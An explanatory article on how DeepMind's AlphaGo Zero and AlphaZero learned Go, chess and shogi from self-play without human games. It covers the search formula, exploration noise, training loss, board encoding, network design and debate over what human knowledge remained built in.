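# AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as a test of learning without human games

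## What the experiments set out to test

In October 2017 DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind's earlier Go programs, all called AlphaGo, had started by learning from records of games between people. One of them beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero used no such records. It started from random moves, played millions of games against itself and became stronger than every earlier AlphaGo. In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which used almost the same method for chess, shogi and Go. Both programs bear on an old question in machine learning, which is whether a machine has to learn from people before it can outplay them.

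### The three games

In Go, chess and shogi, two players take turns, both can see the whole position, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Go players place black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds and captures it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In chess, each side has 16 pieces on an 8 × 8 board, different pieces move in different ways, and the aim is to trap the enemy king. In shogi, or Japanese chess, each side has 20 pieces on a 9 × 9 board. Players can later return the pieces they capture to the board as their own, so the board does not empty as it does in chess.

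A typical position has about 35 possible moves in chess, 92 in shogi and 250 in Go, according to *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs (Plaat, 2020). The estimated number of possible positions is 10⁴⁷ in chess, 10⁷¹ in shogi and 10¹⁷⁰ in Go.

Go was difficult for programs both because of its size and because its positions are hard to evaluate. A chess program can roughly judge who is ahead by counting pieces, and it can refine that estimate by looking ahead very fast. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. In Go, the stones are all alike, strong players seldom capture many of them, and a stone's effect may show only near the end of the game. Programmers never found a quick scoring rule that worked, and Plaat recounts that Go programs stayed at amateur level for years.

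### How a program picks a move

Programs in the AlphaGo family rely on two estimates and a search. The policy assigns a probability to each possible move in a position. The value estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Both estimates come from neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights.

The search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it as a series of simulations in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero. Each simulation starts at the root and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the program has not yet evaluated. The program favors moves with good average results so far, and it adds a bonus for moves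 that the policy rates highly and the search has seldom tried. The network then estimates the value of the new position, and the program includes that estimate in the average for every move on the path. After many simulations, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

If the policy gives move A a probability of 40% and move B only 5%, early simulations mainly explore A. But if the positions after A have an average value of −0.2 and those after B have an average of +0.3, later simulations shift towards B, and the program plays B. Search can correct a policy in this way, but a move with a probability close to zero may never be explored enough to show that it is good.

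Older Go programs had no network to estimate the value of a new position. They used rollouts instead, finishing the game from that position with fast, partly random moves and recording who won.

Training sets the network's weights, and it can be supervised learning or reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the network is given examples with answers, here positions paired with the moves that people chose, and training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match. In reinforcement learning, the program isn't given correct answers. It acts and receives a reward, a number that training is designed to increase, and the weights shift so that actions with good outcomes become more likely. In these programs the reward is the result of the game. Self-play means training on games that the program plays against itself. DeepMind uses the term *tabula rasa*, Latin for a blank slate,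 for starting self-play from random weights with no human games.

Researchers measure the strength of such programs in Elo points, where only the difference between two ratings matters. Under the usual formula, a player rated d points above another has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 200 points therefore means winning about 75% of games, and a lead of 400 points about 91%.

### How AlphaGo used human games

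The first published version, AlphaGo Fan, is named after Fan Hui, the European champion, whom it beat 5–0 in London in October 2015. No program had previously beaten a professional on even terms. DeepMind described the program in *Nature* in January 2016.

The human data behind it came from KGS, an internet Go server. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), a survey of game-playing programs, the data consisted of 160,000 games by players whom the server graded 6 to 9 dan. Dan grades mark advanced players, and on an internet server both amateurs and professionals hold them. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) gives 28.4 million positions for training, each with the move the human played. DeepMind kept another million for testing. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, rounded the total to "30 million moves".

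Training had three stages. First, a 13-layer network learned to predict human moves. It got 57% of them right, compared with the previous record of 44%. Its input had 48 layers of information about each point of the board, chosen by DeepMind's researchers. Besides the positions of the stones, these included how many stones a move would capture and whether a "ladder", a chase that can run across the whole board, would succeed. Without any search, this network played at roughly amateur 3-dan level. A second, much cruder network, used for rollouts, predicted only 24% of human moves but ran 1,500 times faster.

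In the second stage, a copy of the 13-layer network played against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its weights to favour moves that led to wins. This took one day and, according to Plaat, about 1.28 million games. The refined network won 80% of its games against the human-trained network it had started from. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that uses search, without using search itself. The human-trained network had won 11% against Pachi.

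The third stage produced the value network. The refined policy played 30 million games against itself, and the researchers trained a new network to predict the winner from one position in each game. They took only one because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share a result, so a network can memorise them instead of learning to evaluate positions.

For match play, AlphaGo Fan combined these parts in a tree search and scored each new position by giving equal weight to the value network and rollouts. The human-trained policy network guided the search, so AlphaGo Fan looked first at the moves that strong human players tend to make. The refined policy network was much stronger when it played on its own, but Plaat reports that the researchers guessed it was less useful in the search because it concentrated on a single move. People choose from a wider range of good moves,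 they suggested, and a search works better with several candidates.

AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul, was similar in most respects to its predecessor. Its networks were larger, and its value network learned from better games, which the full AlphaGo program, including its search, played quickly against itself. DeepMind repeated this procedure several times, and Silver and colleagues later called it an initial step towards the method of AlphaGo Zero. Self-play was thus already a large part of the training before DeepMind stopped using human games. AlphaGo Master, the last version to start from human games, beat leading professionals in 2017.

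| Version | Match or announcement | Human games in training | Opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Yes | Fan Hui, 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Yes | Lee Sedol, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | January and May 2017 | Yes | Top professionals online, 60–0; Ke Jie, 3–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | No | AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | No | Stockfish (chess), Elmo (shogi), AlphaGo Zero (a version with three days' training) |

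### Why human games seemed necessary

A program that moves at random mostly reaches positions that no competent player would reach. In Go, it also has about 250 moves to choose from each turn and receives only the final result, from which it can learn little about which moves led to that result. Records of human games let AlphaGo skip this stage. Earlier self-taught programs also gave little reason to expect that a program could do without such records.

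That history begins with Arthur Samuel, who started work on a checkers program for an IBM computer in 1949. The program scored positions with a human-designed formula and learned how much weight to give each term. Later versions learned from professional games as well as from self-play, and the program had reached amateur level by the 1970s.

The great early success of self-play was in backgammon, where Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, started from random weights and learned from games against itself. *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* separates two results that later accounts often conflate. With only a raw description of the board, the network reached a strong intermediate level. After Tesauro added handcrafted features to its input, it came close to the world's best players. TD-Gammon therefore learned without human games, but its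 best version still relied on human knowledge of backgammon.

Attempts to repeat the feat in chess, Othello and Go had disappointing results. In *KnightCap*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver collected several reasons why backgammon might be a special case. The games are quick, so a program can play hundreds of thousands of them. Small changes in the position tend to cause small changes in the chances of winning, which makes those chances easier for a network to learn. The dice force the program into varied positions. And a program can play competitively against people while looking only one move ahead, which would be hopeless in chess.

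Their own chess program, KnightCap, gave direct evidence against self-play. It began with hand-set values for the pieces (a pawn 1, a knight or bishop 4, a rook 6, a queen 12) and zero for everything else it could take into account. Over three days and 308 games against people and programs on an internet chess server, its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, about the level of a human master. A companion paper, *TDLeaf(lambda)*, reports that a version trained on 600 games against itself lost a 100-game match to the version trained on the server by 11 points to 89. The paper's explanation is that chess has no dice, so a program that always picks its best move plays much the same game over and over, and those games look little like the ones it will play against other opponents.

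The KnightCap experiment gave good reason to be wary of naive self-play, but it could not show what self-play would do at a larger scale. It used 600 games, far fewer than the millions AlphaGo Zero would play, and KnightCap evaluated positions with a simple weighted sum, not a deep network.

The results in Go were poorer still. NeuroGo learned by self-play with a network whose design drew on Go concepts such as territory and the connections between stones. A related program, RLGO, judged positions by their 3 × 3 patterns of stones. Silver and colleagues described both as playing at a weak amateur level. They also reviewed the stronger self-play programs in other games, including checkers, Othello, Scrabble and poker, and found that every one used handcrafted features or feature templates. Some had further help, such as hand-picked piece values or an existing program to train against.

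### What DeepMind claimed

Silver and colleagues argued that human data could be a handicap. They wrote that expert records are often expensive, unreliable or missing, and that even reliable ones "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner". They concluded that pure reinforcement learning had reached superhuman level in Go with no knowledge beyond the basic rules, and that it eventually produced much stronger play than training on human expert data.

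In the public announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) dropped the "may" and wrote that the program was more powerful than its predecessors because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

Starting from human games could limit a program's strength in two ways. There is no reason to expect a network that only predicts human moves to play better than the people it copies. Search and self-play had already taken AlphaGo Lee past that limit, since it started from the games of internet players and went on to beat Lee Sedol. It was still possible that a program starting from human habits would search and practise mostly close to those habits, and so level off below the strength that a program without that start would reach.

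DeepMind's statements mix three questions that need different evidence. The simplest is whether a program can reach top strength without human games. A single success is enough to answer it, provided that the measurements of strength are sound and human games were not used indirectly.

It is harder to test whether a program becomes stronger *because* it lacks human games. AlphaGo Zero also differed from AlphaGo Lee in having one network instead of two, taking only the stones as input, using no rollouts and learning by a new algorithm. Silver and Hassabis credited all of these changes with some of the improvement, and named the algorithm as the most important. A win over AlphaGo Lee therefore cannot show what the human games contributed. That requires comparing two programs that differ only in their use of human games.

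Playing strength does not show whether a program is free of human influence. A program that learns without human games can still depend on people for the rules, the format of its board input, and the design of its network and search.

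## How the programs learn from their own games

AlphaGo Zero begins with a network whose weights are random numbers. Its policy has no good reason to prefer one legal move to another, and its values carry no information about who is winning. DeepMind's training procedure turns this network into a strong player by repeating four steps:

1. The program plays games against itself, running a tree search before every move for both sides.
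2. It stores each position from those games with two labels: the share of the search's simulations that went through each move, and the eventual winner.
3. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its policy comes closer to those shares and its value comes closer to the result.
4. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games.

Silver and colleagues call the shares *search probabilities* and write them as π. They ran self-play, training and the testing of new networks at the same time, and nobody intervened after a run began.

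At first, the only reliable information comes from the rules, which determine who won each finished game. The search also applies them whenever a simulation reaches the end of a game. The network can begin to learn from these results to distinguish won positions from lost ones near the end. The search can then steer towards the won positions, which makes the results a better guide to earlier positions too.

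AlphaZero uses the same loop with a few changes. Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind first described the changes in a 2017 preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They published a revised account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in *Science* in December 2018.

### How the search divides its simulations

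At each position in the tree, the search gives every legal move a score and follows the move with the highest one:

score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

- Q is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through this move, from the viewpoint of the player choosing it. It is 0 for a move the search has not tried.
- P is the probability that the network's policy gives the move.
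- N is the number of simulations that have taken the move (its visits).
- "Total visits" is the sum of N over all the moves in the position.
- c is a constant that the designers set. A larger c makes the search explore more.

Suppose c is 1 and a Go position has had 100 visits, so the square root is 10. The search has tried three moves:

| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
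| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 80 | 0.60 × 10 / 81 = 0.074 | 0.174 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 19 | 0.10 × 10 / 20 = 0.050 | 0.100 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 × 10 / 2 = 0.050 | 0.050 |

If 290 other legal moves share the remaining probability of 0.29 equally, each has a P of 0.001. Each has no visits and a score of 0.01, so the next simulation takes move A.

After choosing A, the search applies the same rule at every position, for both players, until it reaches a new one. The network's policy supplies P for each move available there. The search includes the network's value for the new position in the average for each move along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. If the new position is worth −0.71 to the player who chose A, the sum of A's values falls from 8.00 to 7.29. Dividing by 81 visits gives a new Q of 0.09.

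Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, so the policy matters less as the search goes on. Older versions of MCTS also gave a bonus to moves that had been visited less, but that bonus did not depend on a policy.

In AlphaZero, c rises slowly with the number of visits. *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (erenon, 2018), a copy on GitHub of DeepMind's simplified outline of the program, sets it to 1.25 + ln((total visits + 19,653) / 19,652), which is about 1.29 after 800 visits and 5.2 after a million. The increase hardly matters during training, but it makes the long searches of a match explore more widely. Straka (2024), in *UCB, Monte Carlo Tree Search, AlphaZero*, a lecture at Charles University in Prague, pointed out that DeepMind published no experiments supporting the constants 1.25 and 19,652 and never explained the form of the bonus in its AlphaGo and AlphaZero papers.

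### Keeping the games varied

AlphaGo Zero adds randomness to avoid repeating much the same game against itself, which is what KnightCap did. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, it picks each move with a probability equal to that move's share of the visits. In the example, it would play A 80% of the time, B 19% and C 1%. After move 30, it always plays the most visited move.

Silver and colleagues express both rules with one formula, in which the chance of playing a move is proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count. The temperature τ is 1 for the first 30 moves and close to zero after that. The 2017 AlphaZero preprint describes picking moves in proportion to visits and mentions no cut-off, but the pseudocode has the same 30-move limit.

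Random selection cannot help a move that the search never visits. AlphaGo Zero therefore also adds noise to the policy at the root of the tree:

new P = 0.75 · P + 0.25 · η

Here η is the move's share of a random draw from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces nonnegative shares that add up to 1. The designers chose a setting that gives most of the total to a few moves, because shares spread evenly over all the moves would be too small to give any neglected move a real trial.

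Suppose the draw gives move C a share of 0.4 and spreads the rest thinly. C's P rises from 0.01 to 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1075, and its score becomes 0.1075 × 10 / 2 = 0.54. The noise also lowers A's P to about 0.45 and its score to about 0.16, so the next simulation tries C. A share as large as 0.4 is rare, but a tenth would have been enough. (In a real search the program adds the noise before the first simulation, so C would get its extra visits earlier.)

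If C's average value stays at 0, the search goes back to A after about six more visits. If C turns out to be good, its Q rises and the visits continue. The designers wanted the noise to give any move a chance of being tried, while the search could still reject the bad ones. The noise applies only at the root, so deeper in the tree the search can still miss a strong reply to which the policy gives almost no probability.

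AlphaZero scales the Dirichlet noise to the game, setting α to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of legal moves. As a result, most of the noise falls on about ten moves per position in all three games.

### What the network learns from a position

When a search ends, its visit counts become the training target for the policy. If it stops at the 100 visits in the table, the target π is 0.80 for A, 0.19 for B, 0.01 for C and 0 for the other 290 moves. The target for the value is the result of the game, z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training tries to reduce a single number, the loss:

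loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

- v is the network's value for the position, and p is its policy, the list of probabilities for all the moves.
- (z − v)² is the squared error of the value.
- −π · log p is the cross-entropy. To compute it, multiply each move's target by the natural logarithm of its probability in the policy, add up the results and reverse the sign. It is smallest when p equals π.
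- θ stands for all the network's weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. This term discourages large weights, which helps to stop the network from memorising its examples.
- c is 0.0001 here. It has nothing to do with the c in the search formula.

If the network's value for the example position was 0.20 and the player to move won, the value term is (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64. The policy term is −(0.80 × ln 0.60 + 0.19 × ln 0.10 + 0.01 × ln 0.01) ≈ 0.89. Without the weight term, which does not depend on the position, the loss is 1.53.

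Training changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In this position, that raises A's probability from 0.60 towards 0.80 and B's from 0.10 towards 0.19, and lowers the probabilities of the 290 moves the search never visited. C's probability already matches its target. The value rises from 0.20 towards 1. The result of one game is weak evidence of how good a position is, but over many similar positions the value settles near the average result.

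If the player had lost, the value term would have been (−1 − 0.20)² = 1.44, and training would have lowered the predicted value. The policy target would have been the same, because it depends on the search and not on who won. In AlphaGo Fan's self-play stage, by contrast, a bad move in a won game also gained probability. AlphaGo Zero has a separate policy target for every position, so it relies much less on the final result to distinguish good moves from bad ones.

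At each training step, AlphaGo Zero used 2,048 positions drawn at random from its latest 500,000 games. AlphaZero used 4,096 positions, and its pseudocode keeps the latest million games. Older games drop out, so the network learns from recent, generally stronger play.

### Why the search can teach the network

The loop is a form of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation estimates how well the current way of playing does from each position, and policy improvement uses those estimates to find better moves. In AlphaGo Zero, the results of self-play games provide the evaluation and the search provides the improvement. The network suggests moves without looking ahead, and the search runs many simulations of what could follow to find better ones. Training then adjusts the network to suggest those better moves without a search.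 The next search starts from the improved suggestions and can improve them further.

An earlier project on Atari video games, which Silver and colleagues cite, also trained a network on the output of a tree search. But that search never used the trained network, so it could not improve as the network did.

The network learns from the search, so the search has to play better than the network does alone. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the move with the highest probability, and 5,185 when it used a search of five seconds per move. The searches used for training took only about 0.4 seconds, so the search's advantage over the network during training was probably smaller than those ratings suggest.

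*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) explains the improvement mathematically by showing that the visit shares approximate the probabilities that maximize average Q minus a penalty for moving away from the network's policy. The penalty shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(total visits), so the target stays close to the network's policy after a few simulations and depends mostly on the search results after many.

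*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the ideal probabilities as essentially those that give every move the same search score. The search moves towards equal scores because it always visits the move with the highest score, and each visit reduces that move's bonus.

The same analysis shows when visit counts make a poor target. If the search finds a good move late, it may need many more simulations before the counts reflect it. The counts are whole numbers, so a small search can produce only coarse probabilities. An unvisited move also gets a target of 0, so in the example, training lowers the probabilities of 290 moves only because the search never tried them.

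In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, a version of AlphaZero that used the exact solution instead of visit counts did better on Atari games and simulated control tasks, especially with small searches. The experiments did not include chess or Go. The weakness of visit counts probably mattered less in chess than in Go, where the same 800 simulations have to cover about seven times as many legal moves.

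When a program can evaluate every position exactly, policy iteration never makes play worse. AlphaGo Zero has no such guarantee, because its network only approximates the targets and is trained on a tiny fraction of all positions, so the evidence that the loop works is experimental. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the swings in strength or sudden forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. They also reported that AlphaZero performed similarly in all their independent runs.

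### Balancing the quality and cost of games

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each self-play move and AlphaZero ran 800. More simulations produce better moves and better training targets, but fewer games on the same hardware. AlphaZero took 40 milliseconds per move in chess, 80 in shogi and 200 in Go.

AlphaGo Zero saved more computing time by resigning games that it had clearly lost. This could distort the training data, because a game resigned too early would be recorded as a loss even if the program could have won it. The designers therefore disabled resignation in 10% of games. The program used these games to set its resignation threshold automatically, so that fewer than 5% of resignations would come in games it could have won.

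DeepMind also tested each new network before using it to generate training games. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. Whichever network was then the best generated the next 25,000 self-play games. The margin made it unlikely that a network would take over by luck, since two equally strong players would produce such a result only about 2% of the time. But a 55% score corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, so the test often rejects smaller real improvements.

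AlphaZero does not require new weights to win a comparison match before using them. It keeps one network, updates it continually and always uses the latest weights for self-play. It still reached superhuman strength in all three games, which shows that learning from self-play can work without the match. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero differ in too many other ways for their results to show which rule is better.

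### Tuning the search

The search has several settings that are not learned in training, such as the constant c. DeepMind chose these settings for AlphaGo Zero using Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each trial takes a lot of computation. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team had used the method on earlier versions.

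At first, the team varied one setting at a time and played 1,000 games for each value. Even with 400 graphics processors, testing five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days. Bayesian optimisation needs fewer games because it fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the win rate of each untested combination and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The method then tests the combination with the largest expected improvement. With this approach, the team needed only 50 games per combination.

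Two rounds of tuning before the Lee Sedol match raised AlphaGo's win rate against its untuned self from 50% to 63.2% (a gain of 94 Elo points) and 64.4% (103 points). The team also tuned the fast players that generated training games, and four key versions gained between 129 and 300 points. The best values were often far from those the engineers had chosen by hand, and some worked only in combination.

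Tuning also influenced the design of AlphaGo Zero. As the earlier versions improved, the optimiser gave the value network more and more weight relative to rollouts. Chen and colleagues report that this eventually led the team to drop rollouts. Part of AlphaGo Zero's design therefore came from experiments on programs that had started from human games.

Silver and colleagues tuned AlphaGo Zero's search with a network from a preliminary run, choosing the settings that won the most self-play games. They tuned it again for the 40-day run, using the network from the three-day run. The time they report for each run therefore excludes this preparation. AlphaZero used the same search settings for all three games, except for the exploration noise, which is good evidence that the method does not need separate tuning for each game.

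### The size of the runs

| Run | Self-play games | Simulations per move | Training steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 1,600 | 700,000 | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 1,600 | 3.1 million | 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 800 | 700,000 | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 800 | 700,000 | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go (2017 preprint) | 21 million | 800 | 700,000 | 34 hours |
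| AlphaZero, Go (2018 paper) | 140 million | 800 | 700,000 | 13 days |

These times are short because many machines worked in parallel. AlphaGo Zero played its matches on a single machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, but its training used far more hardware, including 64 graphics processors just to update the network. *AlphaZero Results* (McAllester, 2020) estimates that the three-day run contained about eight years of thinking time, or about a thousand searches running at once. That estimate implies about 130 moves per game. With 200 moves per game, it would be about 12 years and 1,500 searches.

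AlphaZero used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play its training games. Nine hours of chess on these chips equals about five years on a single TPU, and 13 days of Go equals about 178 years. A separate group of second-generation TPUs trained the network. The preprint lists 64 of them, and the 2018 paper lists 16.

The preprint and the 2018 paper differ most on Go. On a computer Go mailing list, Yamashita compared their figures for games and training time and asked whether the change was a typo. DeepMind appears to have trained the Go program again, because other figures changed too. In the preprint, AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 165,000 steps and 8 hours, and at that pace 700,000 steps would take 34 hours. In the 2018 paper, it did so after 74,000 steps and 30 hours, and at that pace 700,000 steps would take about 12 days. DeepMind (2018) gave 13 days in its public announcement. The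 learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, also changed. It starts at 0.2 for every game in the preprint but at 0.02 for Go in the pseudocode.

The later run produced about 200 new games per training step, compared with 30 in the earlier one. If both runs kept a steady pace, AlphaZero had played about 15 million games when it passed AlphaGo Lee in the later run and about 5 million in the earlier one. The later run needed fewer than half as many training steps but three times as many games, so comparisons of how fast AlphaZero learned Go depend on whether speed is measured in steps, games or hours.

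## Listing what people still supplied: rules, board encoding and network

DeepMind's researchers made many decisions for the program before a training run began, and their papers list the ones that depend on the game. Silver and colleagues give four for AlphaGo Zero, which they describe as everything someone would have to replace before the program could learn another game: the rules, a method of scoring, an input shaped like the board, and the board's symmetry. Their list for AlphaZero drops symmetry and adds two items: the encoding of special rules and piece moves, and the scaling of the exploration noise to the number of legal moves.

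### The rules inside the search

AlphaGo Zero's search runs on an exact simulator of Go. When a simulation follows a move down the tree, the simulator removes any captured stones and lists the legal replies, or scores the game if it has ended. AlphaZero has an equivalent simulator for each of its games. Neither program has to learn that a surrounded stone comes off the board or that a bishop moves diagonally, and their searches never contain an impossible position.

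Silver and colleagues scored Go training games with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a mechanical method that gives each player their stones on the board plus the empty points that connect only to those stones. They chose it because, under the rules people use, the players must first settle which stones are dead, meaning that they could not escape capture. Two programs making random moves cannot do that, and they may stop while the borders between their territories are still open. The researchers scored all matches and test games under Chinese rules.

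The designers also had to limit the length of games, since some could otherwise go on almost indefinitely. In AlphaGo Zero, a game ends when both players pass or after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board. AlphaZero's chess and shogi games count as draws if they exceed a maximum length based on typical game length. Go games that reach the limit are scored under Tromp-Taylor rules from the final board position.

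### The board as a stack of grids

The network receives a position as a stack of grids, called planes, each the size of the board. AlphaGo Zero's input has 17 planes. Eight show the stones of the player to move, with one plane for the current position and one for each of the previous seven. Each plane has 1s where that player has stones and 0s elsewhere. Another eight show the opponent's stones in the same way. The last plane shows whether Black or White is to move.

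The network needs the planes showing earlier positions because Go forbids a move that recreates one, so the current stones alone do not show which moves are legal. It needs the colour plane because White receives extra points, called komi, for moving second (7.5 in DeepMind's matches), and the board does not show which player receives them.

Chess needs more planes, 119 in total. AlphaZero has one for each of the six types of piece on each side and two for how often the position has occurred, and these 14 are repeated for each of eight positions. Seven more planes give the colour, the move count, each side's castling rights and the number of moves without progress. Shogi needs 362, partly because the input also has to include the captured pieces each player holds.

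The designers also chose a format for the moves. In chess, the policy is a stack of 73 planes. The square identifies the piece to pick up, and the plane specifies how it moves. Of these planes, 56 cover straight and diagonal moves of one to seven squares, eight cover knight moves, and nine cover pawn promotions to pieces other than a queen. That gives 4,672 possible moves, most of them illegal in any one position, and the program sets the probability of each illegal move to zero. Silver and colleagues also tried a plain list of moves with no spatial arrangement, which made training slightly slower but gave an almost identical final result.

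None of these planes contains advice about good play. A queen and a pawn differ only in which plane marks them, and the input doesn't include the pieces' relative values. AlphaGo Fan's input, by contrast, included handcrafted features such as whether a ladder would work.

### What AlphaGo Zero left out

AlphaGo Zero could fill its own eyes, a move that every earlier Go program had excluded, according to Silver and colleagues. An eye is an empty point surrounded by a player's own stones. A group with two separate eyes is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once, so a player who fills one of them can lose the whole group. Earlier programs excluded the move for this reason, while AlphaGo Zero had to learn from lost games that it is usually a mistake.

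AlphaGo Zero also dropped rollouts and the handcrafted rules by which older programs chose moves within the search tree. AlphaGo Master already used the same network design, search and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it kept the handcrafted input and rollouts of AlphaGo Lee.

### Symmetry, used in one program and dropped in the next

Rotating or reflecting a Go board produces an equivalent position, so every position has eight versions (four rotations and their mirror images). AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight, so each game supplied eight times as much data. During the search, it also randomly rotated or reflected each new position before evaluating it, so that errors tied to one orientation would tend to average out.

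Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns move in only one direction and castling differs between kingside and queenside. AlphaZero therefore did not use symmetry in any game, including Go. It still won 61% of its games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, and Silver and colleagues concluded that a general method could perform as well as one that exploited symmetry.

It is harder to work out how much more training AlphaZero needed without symmetry, because both of its Go runs used far more games than AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. The smaller run, in the 2017 preprint, used about four times as many games with half as many simulations per move, and that version also won 60 of 100 games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero. If the games were about equally long, it did a little over twice as much searching in training as AlphaGo Zero. The two programs differed in other ways, so the lack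 of symmetry may not explain all of the extra searching.

### A network borrowed from image recognition

Silver and colleagues based the network on the best designs for recognising images and chose the training settings to match. The network's main component is the convolutional layer, which passes small filters over the board. Each filter covers a 3 × 3 patch, multiplies the numbers in it by learned weights and adds the results to produce one number for the centre of the patch. The weights are the same at every point, so what a filter learns about a shape in one corner applies to the same shape elsewhere.

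A convolutional layer combines information only from neighbouring points. Each additional layer extends the reach by one point, so connecting opposite edges of a Go board takes 18 layers. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network has 39 layers and its larger one has 79, with 256 filters in each layer. The designers grouped the layers into residual blocks to make such deep networks trainable. A block contains two convolutional layers and a connection that adds the block's input to its output, so the layers only have to learn a correction to the input. After the last block, the network splits into two short branches, one for the policy and one for the value.

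A convolutional network suits Go well. The rules are the same all over the board, apart from the edges, and captures depend on liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones. A 3 × 3 filter covers the points next to each stone. The network suits chess less well, because the same arrangement of pieces can mean different things in different places. A pawn, for example, may advance two squares only from its starting rank and promotes only on the last. A queen can also give checkmate from across the board, outside the reach of a small filter. AlphaZero still used the same network design for chess, shogi and Go.

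### How much the network design was worth

DeepMind tested the network design by training four versions on the same data, the last 2 million self-play games of an earlier AlphaGo Zero run. Two used residual blocks, and two used the 12 plain convolutional layers of AlphaGo Lee. In each pair, one version combined policy and value in a single network, and the other used a separate network for each. All four then played using AlphaGo Zero's search, with five seconds per move.

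The designers chose a residual network, which added more than 600 Elo points, and combined policy and value in one network, which added about another 600. A lead of 1,200 points corresponds to winning about 99.9% of games.

The 600-point gain from residual blocks includes the effect of depth, because the residual networks had more than three times as many layers as the plain ones. Joining policy and value helped partly because one network runs faster than two, leaving time for more simulations. Silver and colleagues thought it more important that learning both tasks pushed the network towards features useful for both. The joined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting results.

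Because the training games were fixed, the test measures how well each design learns from existing strong play. In a full run, a weaker network would also have produced weaker games to learn from. It might have fallen further behind, or caught up with more training.

### Was the slate blank?

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that DeepMind was wrong to describe its programs as starting *tabula rasa*. He wrote cognition as a function of four things:

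cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be very small, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward, so the system would have to learn everything else from experience.

In the AlphaGo family, Marcus argued, only the experience came from learning. DeepMind's programmers had built in the tree search, the convolutional layers, the rules, the structure of the board and the treatment of symmetry. Most of the 17 people who wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper also knew Go well, and one of them was Fan Hui, AlphaGo Fan's former opponent. (The paper credits Fan Hui with work on testing the program and advising on the project, but not with designing the learning algorithm or the search.)

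Marcus compared these programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received only the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. It had no rules, tree search or extra data from symmetry. He assumed that this system could not have mastered Go and inferred that AlphaGo's additional structure accounted for part of its strength. He also suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go and not published the failure, but he offered no evidence for this.

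He also pointed out that each trained program was narrow. A person who knows Go can play on a smaller board, try to lose on purpose or say whether a position is symmetrical. AlphaGo Zero could do none of this without new training or new programming. The network's design partly explains this limitation. Its filters would work on a board of any size, but the final layer of the policy has 362 outputs, one for each point of a 19 × 19 board and one for passing.

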